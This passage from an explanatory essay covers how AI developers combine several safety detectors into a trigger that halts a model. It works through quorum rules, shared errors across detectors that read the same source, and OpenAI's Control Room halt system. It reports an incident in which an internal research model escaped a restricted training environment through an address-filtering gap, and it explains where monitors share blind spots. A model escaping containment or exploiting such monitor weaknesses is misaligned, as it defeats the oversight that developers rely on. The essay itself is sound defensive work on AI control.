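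A hidden failure is more dangerous. A channel stuck on a normal reading looks healthy but never votes to trip, so a two-out-of-three system becomes two-out-of-two. Regular tests can reveal the stuck channel. Engineers can also design a channel so that losing power counts as a vote to trip.

AI developers face the same choice when a detector crashes. If a three-out-of-five quorum counts the crashed detector as an alarm, only two of the other four must agree, and the false positive rate rises from 0.12% to 1.4%. If it counts the detector as silent, three of the other four must agree, and the true positive rate falls from 94% to 82%. The best treatment depends on why detectors crash. If crashes are equally common in dangerous and harmless cases, the trigger should ignore the crashed detector and calculate the odds of danger from the rest. The chance of danger is then 7.9% when three out of four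 detectors raise an alarm, compared with 1.8% for three out of five. If attackers can make a detector crash, the crash is evidence of an attack.

Channels that vote together measure the same thing. A normal temperature doesn't cancel a dangerous pressure, so a plant can hold a separate vote on each and trip if either one reaches its quorum. Similarly, a detector for biological weapons shouldn't need support from a detector for cyberattacks. Ali and colleagues' software checks gene-editing plans for five different kinds of hazard and combines the risk scores r_i as follows:

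combined risk = 1 − Π(1 − r_i)

If two checks score 0.6 and 0.3 and the others score zero, the combined risk is 1 − 0.4 × 0.7, or 0.72. Another score can raise the result but never lower it, so a low score on one hazard doesn't reduce the concern about another.

Industrial engineers can also estimate error rates more easily, because they can test a pressure sensor against known pressures. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (2026) treats the structured safety arguments used in other industries as a goal for AI, but acknowledges that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power is difficult because each new level of capability brings complex new behaviour. The error rates that an AI developer puts into a voting table may therefore be out of date by the next model.

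### How AI companies halt their models

OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks the company's research jobs, including training and evaluation, and can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to pause or end a job. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a monitor sends the job's identification number to Control Room. When the job next requests output from the model, the software running the model checks whether the job still has permission and blocks the request if it doesn't. The delay comes from stored copies of these permissions, and OpenAI wants to make the halt immediate.

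If Control Room breaks down, or if someone turns it off or tampers with it, the software refuses all requests from the jobs it covers. This is like counting a failed channel as a vote to trip. The choice is reasonable for research jobs, which can usually wait, but would be risky for an AI that controlled equipment. OpenAI's public services have separate means of stopping a model.

Deciding to stop can take much longer than the halt itself. OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring found something worrying. The safety, security and research teams step in when a critical security boundary has likely been breached. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they cannot conclusively show within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The two steps could take an hour, about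 a hundred times as long as the halt. According to 凤凰网's later report on Control Room, monitors can also pause a job directly when the risk is high enough.

The rule for the three teams requires proof that the alarm is false, rather than proof that the danger is real. This suits a pause, which is worthwhile even when the chance of danger is small. But pauses can be expensive. In August 2026, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks while it strengthened its safeguards, and it said that raising its security standards had caused great cost and delay. The monitoring alone uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the monitored models use to produce their output.

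OpenAI sometimes needs only one kind of evidence to stop a training job. According to a Japanese report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), OpenAI automatically stops a job if monitoring detects that the model has reached the internet, which its training environments are supposed to prevent. The cost rule can justify this if false alarms are very rare. An alarm from a single detector with a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 0.001% would raise the chance of danger from 1 in 10,000 to 89%. That is stronger evidence than alarms from four of the five ordinary detectors.

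A correct decision to halt is useless if the halt fails. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that this happened on September 20, 2026, when an internal research model escaped a restricted training environment through a gap in the filtering of internet addresses. A quorum that catches 94% of dangers would stop only 89% of them if the halt failed one time in twenty. Even a halt that works within 35 seconds is too slow to prevent a single destructive command.

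The four automated layers of OpenAI's monitoring work in sequence, and OpenAI's descriptions of them don't mention a vote. If all four layers had to flag a case before anyone acted, and each independently flagged 80% of real dangers, all four would flag only 41% of those dangers.

Anthropic's published limits on blocked commands for its coding agent count only one monitor's decisions. It is unclear whether any company requires a quorum of different detectors before halting a model.

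## How can a quorum be made to withstand shared errors?

With a quorum of k, any k alarms start the response, even if one misleading document caused all of them. A better rule would account for which detectors are likely to be wrong together. Distributed computing, which studies how separate computers can work together when some of them fail, has a method for this.

### A list of joint failures

Designers in this field write down which components could fail at the same time. *DAG-based Consensus with Asymmetric Trust* (2025) credits the approach to Malkhi and Reiter and uses the term fail-prone set for each group on the list. In an AI trigger, a listed set would contain all the detectors that could raise a false alarm for one reason, such as an error in a record they all read. The rule is then:

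respond if, for every listed set, at least one detector outside that set has fired

When a case is harmless, all the detectors that raise an alarm should belong to one listed set. If they don't, either the danger is real or the list is incomplete.

An ordinary quorum is a special case of this rule. When the list contains all 36 possible pairs of nine detectors, the rule gives a quorum of three. *Asymmetric Distributed Trust* (2019) describes the assumption behind such a list, that every group of a given size is equally likely to fail. This is rarely true of AI detectors, because three that read the same document are much more likely to be wrong together than three that read different ones. The effective number of detectors reflects this only as an average, while the list identifies which detectors may fail together.

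### Nine detectors reading three sources

Suppose nine detectors monitor a coding agent. Three read the conversation, three read the log of the agent's commands, and three read the history of the user's account. The developer lists each group of three as a set that could fail together, because its detectors read the same record. Three alarms from the conversation then count as one and don't start a response, but one alarm from the conversation and one from the command log do.

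In the earlier example of an authorised test of a company's login page, the request may set off all three conversation detectors. But the tool log shows commands aimed only at the company's own systems, and the account history shows months of similar work. The six detectors on those sources don't go off, so the trigger doesn't fire, although it would have if the quorum were any three of the nine detectors.

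Some evidence suggests that detectors with the same inputs make the same errors. Li, Sarna and Lin (2025), in *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models*, trained eight models to predict house prices in California, each with a different input left out. The errors of all eight were moderately to strongly correlated. Different algorithms trained on the same housing data also had positively correlated errors. Some of this correlation probably comes from prices that nobody could have predicted from those inputs, since every model will underestimate prices in an unusually expensive district. Similarly, a record that leaves out an important fact will mislead any detector that relies on it.

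The most direct test so far comes from payment approval, where agreement lets an action go ahead instead of stopping it. In *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors*, Zanolini (2026) found that a rule that counted sources blocked 0.9% of correct payments, while the best rule that counted votes blocked 7.4% at the same level of safety.

A simple model shows when counting sources helps a safety trigger. Suppose that each source is misleading in 4.5% of harmless cases, independently of the others, and that all three of its detectors then fire. When a source is not misleading, each of its detectors still fires by itself 0.5% of the time. Each detector's false positive rate is then about 5%, as in the earlier examples. The chance that a source produces at least one false alarm is:

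a = 0.045 + 0.955 × (1 − 0.995³) ≈ 5.9%

The chance that at least two of the three sources do so is:

3a²(1 − a) + a³ ≈ 1.0%

The table compares this rule with ordinary quorums. It gives false positive rates for this model and for nine detectors that err independently. The last two columns assume that the danger is visible in all three sources and that each detector independently fires on 80% of clear dangers and 50% of disguised ones.

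| Rule | False positive rate, misleading sources | False positive rate, independent errors | True positive rate, clear danger | True positive rate, disguised danger |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Any three alarms | 12.9% | 0.84% | 99.97% | 91.0% |
| Any four alarms | 0.95% | 0.06% | 99.7% | 74.6% |
| Alarms from two sources | 1.0% | 5.5% | 99.98% | 95.7% |
| Three alarms, from at least two sources | 0.95% | 0.81% | 99.96% | 90.4% |

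One misleading source can produce three alarms, so an ordinary quorum needs four to guard against it. The two-source rule gives about the same protection with two alarms. Both rules catch clear dangers about equally well, but the two-source rule catches many more disguised ones.

If the detectors err independently, however, the two-source rule's false positive rate is 5.5%, slightly worse than a single detector's, because nine detectors produce many stray alarms and two of them often come from different sources. A developer should therefore use this rule only after finding that most false alarms come from misleading sources. If the developer is unsure, requiring three alarms from at least two sources is safer, since its false positive rate stays below 1% in both models.

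Even a 1% false positive rate is too high for rare dangers. If 1 in 10,000 cases is dangerous, about 99 in 100 alarms would still be false. More than half of these false alarms would come from cases in which two sources are misleading at once, which this list doesn't cover. Requiring all three sources to raise an alarm would cut the false positive rate to 0.02%, but the trigger would then catch only 67% of disguised dangers.

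### Sources that overlap

If the tool log contains text copied from the conversation, one misleading sentence could set off detectors on both. The developer should then list those six detectors as one set. An alarm from the conversation and another from the log would no longer meet the quorum, but an alarm from either one and another from the account history would.

Detectors on different sources may also use the same language model. If a flaw in that model could set off one detector on each source, those three detectors form another listed set. The trigger would then ignore two alarms from this set but still respond to two alarms that differ in both source and model. An ordinary quorum can't tell these cases apart, because both have two alarms.

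Activation probes seem to make somewhat different mistakes from text classifiers, but the model computes the activations they use from the same conversation, so a convincing lie in the text could cause errors in both. It would be safer not to count a probe as independent of the text classifiers until tests show otherwise.

Each added set makes the rule stricter, and too long a list would prevent any response. The developer also has to consider faults that keep detectors from signaling. If the conversation record becomes unavailable, the six detectors on the other two sources can still meet the two-source rule. If there were only two sources, losing one would disable the trigger.

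*Asymmetric Distributed Trust* gives a stricter condition for many computer networks. No three listed sets may together contain every component. The nine detectors fail this condition because the three sources cover all of them. But the condition is for systems whose members must reach agreement, and where some members may send different messages to different members. A trigger that receives every detector's report directly can work with fewer sources.

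### Dangers that only one source shows

Suppose an agent copies a company's access keys while the user's request and account history look normal. Only the tool log shows the danger. If each of the log's three detectors has a true positive rate of 80%, at least one of them fires in 99.2% of such cases. The two-source rule responds in only 11.4%, almost always because another source gives a false alarm at the same time.

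The overall effect depends on how common such dangers are. If 20% of clear dangers appear in only one source, the two-source rule catches:

0.8 × 99.98% + 0.2 × 11.4% ≈ 82%

An ordinary quorum of four is no better, catching 10.1% of the dangers that appear in one source. A quorum of three catches 56.5%, but its false positive rate is 12.9% when sources can be misleading. Three alarms from the tool log could mean either a real theft or a misleading log, and a rule that only counts alarms can't distinguish between them.

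The developer could add a source that would also show the theft, such as a record of which programs used the keys. Or the developer could let alarms from a single source pause the task, but require a second source to confirm the danger before a shutdown.

### Can developers create diversity?

Developers often rely on several layers of protection without knowing whether they share weaknesses. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) compares AI safety techniques to slices of Swiss cheese, where an accident happens only when the holes line up. *Reliable Agentic Data Systems* (2026) considers it an open question whether the protective layers of AI agents fail independently enough to give real assurance.

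Software engineers faced the same question when they tried to make programs more reliable by having several teams write the same program and taking a majority vote on the output. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether programs written separately would fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides, from radar data, whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. They worked from one specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass 200 tests before entering the experiment.

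Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs. Six never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But at least two programs failed on 1,255 of the inputs, while Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) gives 127 as the number expected if failures were independent. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

About half the faults occurred in more than one program, and students at different universities made the same mistakes. Four programs compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is mathematically equivalent but can give different results because of rounding. Others tested whether three points lay on a straight line by checking only for an angle of zero, although 180 degrees also gives a straight line. Knight and Leveson concluded that voting might still be useful, but that developers should not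 rely on chance to make programs different.

Later work supported their main result and helped to explain it. Bishop, in *Review of Software Design Diversity*, describes one way in which even unrelated mistakes can produce joint failures. Suppose a program answers yes if any of several conditions is true. A mistake about one condition changes the answer only when all the others are false. Let P₀ be the share of inputs for which that is so, and let q₁ and q₂ be the rates at which two programs make independent mistakes about a condition. The programs then fail on P₀q₁ and P₀q₂ of inputs, and together on P₀q₁q₂, which gives:

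actual joint failures / joint failures expected from independence = P₀q₁q₂ / (P₀q₁ × P₀q₂) = 1 / P₀

If the other conditions are all false for 10% of inputs, joint failures are ten times as common as independence predicts. The missile program combines many conditions in this way. Bishop suggests it may be close to a worst case, so the experiment may overstate how often other kinds of program fail together.

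Safety detectors could have the same problem. A detector that looks for several signs of danger will usually catch an attack that shows many of them, even if it overlooks one, but it will miss an attack that shows only one sign if it overlooks that sign. Two detectors would therefore tend to miss the same attacks, even if they overlooked individual signs independently.

According to Bishop, many of the shared faults in other experiments came from gaps and ambiguities in the specification. In one NASA experiment, groups of three programs failed only about four times less often than a single program on average. In a later flight-control experiment, with better testing and fewer shared faults, the improvement was about thirteenfold. Bishop also cites theoretical work by Littlewood and Miller showing that programs could fail together less often than independence predicts if their developers used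 methods prone to errors on different inputs.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with AI coding agents. They varied the agent, the underlying model and the programming language, and 48 programs passed the initial tests. At least two of these programs failed on 429 of a million inputs, compared with 115 expected if failures were independent. Among pairs of failing programs in different languages, more than half failed on exactly the same inputs. Many made the same geometry error, using the circle through three points when the task called for the smallest circle that contains them.

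Majority votes among three programs reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131, and 68% of the groups had no failures, compared with 56% of single programs. Ron and colleagues consider this strong evidence that voting is useful. But much of the gain comes from outvoting one program that failed 10,469 times. Without it, single programs would average about 173 failures. Voting removed unusual mistakes but did little to reduce the common one. The groups that did fail averaged about 416 failures each, which suggests that most contained two programs with the same fault.

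These experiments suggest that giving the same job to different people or models produces too little diversity. Bishop recommends having the systems do different jobs where possible, so that a mistake in one specification doesn't affect them all. For example, Canadian CANDU reactors have two different computer systems that operate separate shutdown mechanisms, with no vote between them. For AI detectors, this would mean using different sources and definitions of danger as well as different models.

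Yang's results on AI agents' actions support the same conclusion. Yang studied a system in which any detector could block an action. For each group of three language models, Yang counted the dangerous actions that all three missed but an added detector caught. Summed over the four possible groups, a fourth language model caught 22 and the fixed rules caught 86, with referrals to a person counted as misses. Even a crude list of 50 patterns, which missed 86% of dangerous actions by itself, caught nine. A detector's accuracy alone is therefore a poor guide to what it adds. But all of Yang's detectors read the same actions, so the study tested different methods, not different sources.

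### Measuring joint errors

The developer needs to know how often detectors err together at the thresholds the system will use. A harmless document that sets off two detectors at low thresholds may set off only one of them, or neither, at higher ones. The developer also has to measure this separately for harmless and dangerous cases.

On harmless cases, the most important figure is how often the whole trigger fires. The developer should also record how often each source sets off several of its detectors, and how often two sources do so together. This can reveal a set that is missing from the list. For a pair of detectors, a useful measure adapted from Gorbett and colleagues is the share of the better detector's false alarms that the other one would veto:

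share vetoed = 1 − P(both fire) / (the lower false positive rate)

If two independent detectors each have a 5% false positive rate, requiring both to agree removes 95% of each one's false alarms. If their errors have a correlation of 0.2, it removes only 76%. In Gorbett and colleagues' tests of probes that judged whether claims were true, the second probe caught only about 40% of the false claims that the better probe accepted.

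The number of harmless cases needed follows from a short calculation. If the trigger's false positive rate is q, the chance of seeing no false alarm in N independent cases is (1 − q)^N. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below q, this chance must be no more than 5%:

N = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − q) ≈ 3 / q

For a limit of 1 in 10,000, this gives the earlier figure of about 30,000 harmless cases without an alarm. For the same confidence, the test needs about 47,000 cases if one false alarm occurs and about 63,000 if two occur.

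A trigger can easily fail this test even though it meets the limit. If it raises a false alarm in 1 of every 20,000 cases on average, it has only a 22% chance of getting through 30,000 cases without one. At 1 in 100,000, the chance is 74%. A developer who wants to pass on the first attempt therefore needs a trigger with a false-alarm rate well below the limit.

At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, about three of 30,000 cases from ordinary traffic will be dangerous, so people have to check whether each alarm was false. They should also pay special attention to groups of users whose harmless work looks dangerous. Suppose one request in 50,000 is an authorised security test and the trigger fires on half of these. This adds only 1 in 100,000 to the overall false positive rate, so the trigger would probably pass, but on a service with ten million requests a day it would interrupt about 100 security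 tests daily.

A quorum that can trigger a shutdown may be impossible to test adequately. If any one of those ten million daily requests could shut the service down, keeping false shutdowns below one a year would require a false positive rate below 1 in 3.65 billion. Showing this would take about 11 billion harmless cases, or three years of traffic, and the developer would probably have replaced the detectors by then. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli similarly argue that tests of software on which lives depend cannot show that separately written programs fail independently when the required failure rates are extremely low.

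Testing for joint misses takes fewer cases because the acceptable rates are higher. To show that the detectors jointly miss no more than 5% of dangers, a developer needs 59 dangerous cases with no joint miss. Showing a rate of no more than 1% takes about 300. In Yang's study, all five detectors missed two of 560 dangerous cases, or 0.4%, but the true rate for such actions could be as high as 1.1%. A developer should also record how many sources showed each danger, because the two-source rule will miss most dangers that only one source reveals.

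These estimates apply only to the conditions of the test. In one of Yang's runs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave false alarms on 6 of 379 harmless actions. In another run with a different setup, a model recorded as the same version gave 76. In a third, a different version answered 50 of the 112 batches sent to one model, and usually only a log entry showed this. Yang recommends recording which version answers each request.

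The pattern of shared misses was more stable than the individual error rates. In each of these runs, the language models tended to miss the same actions, while their misses had little correlation with those of the fixed rules. A list of joint failures may therefore remain useful after the error rates change, although the developer would still have to remeasure the trigger's false positive rate.

### Letting one detector act alone

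An override lets a single detector start the response if its evidence is strong enough. This can catch some of the dangers that only one source shows, but every override also adds false alarms:

trigger's false positive rate ≤ quorum's false positive rate + sum of the overrides' false positive rates

In the earlier bell-curve example, each detector had an alarm threshold of 1.64. An override threshold of 3.72 would let a detector act alone in 0.01% of harmless cases and 11% of dangerous ones. If all nine detectors had such an override and erred independently, the overrides would add about 0.09 percentage points to the false positive rate. For dangers visible in only one source, the true positive rate would rise from 11% to about 37%.

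The override could cause many more false positives if sources can be misleading. In the nine-detector model, at least one source misleads its detectors in 12.9% of harmless cases. If one in ten of those cases produced a score above the override threshold, the two-source rule's false positive rate would more than double, from 1.0% to 2.2%. A high score from one detector measures how strongly it reacted to the source, but does not measure whether the source is reliable.

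Overrides also need very low false positive rates when the quorum is strict. Suppose a developer wants a total false positive rate of no more than 0.01% and divides half of that evenly among nine overrides. Each override may then fire on only about 1 in 180,000 harmless cases, and confirming that rate for one override would take about 540,000 harmless cases without a false alarm.

The response should depend on how strong the evidence is. An override that fires on 11% of dangerous cases and 0.01% of harmless ones multiplies the odds of danger by about 1,100 when it fires. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, the chance of danger is then still only about 10%. That can justify pausing one task, but hardly shutting down the whole service.

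An override is easier to justify when it depends on an event that harmless work almost never produces. For example, OpenAI has a rule of stopping a training job that reaches the internet. A developer could also place a fake access key where no legitimate task would need it and stop any agent that tries to use it. These events can still have harmless causes, such as a badly configured network, so the developer should test these overrides too.
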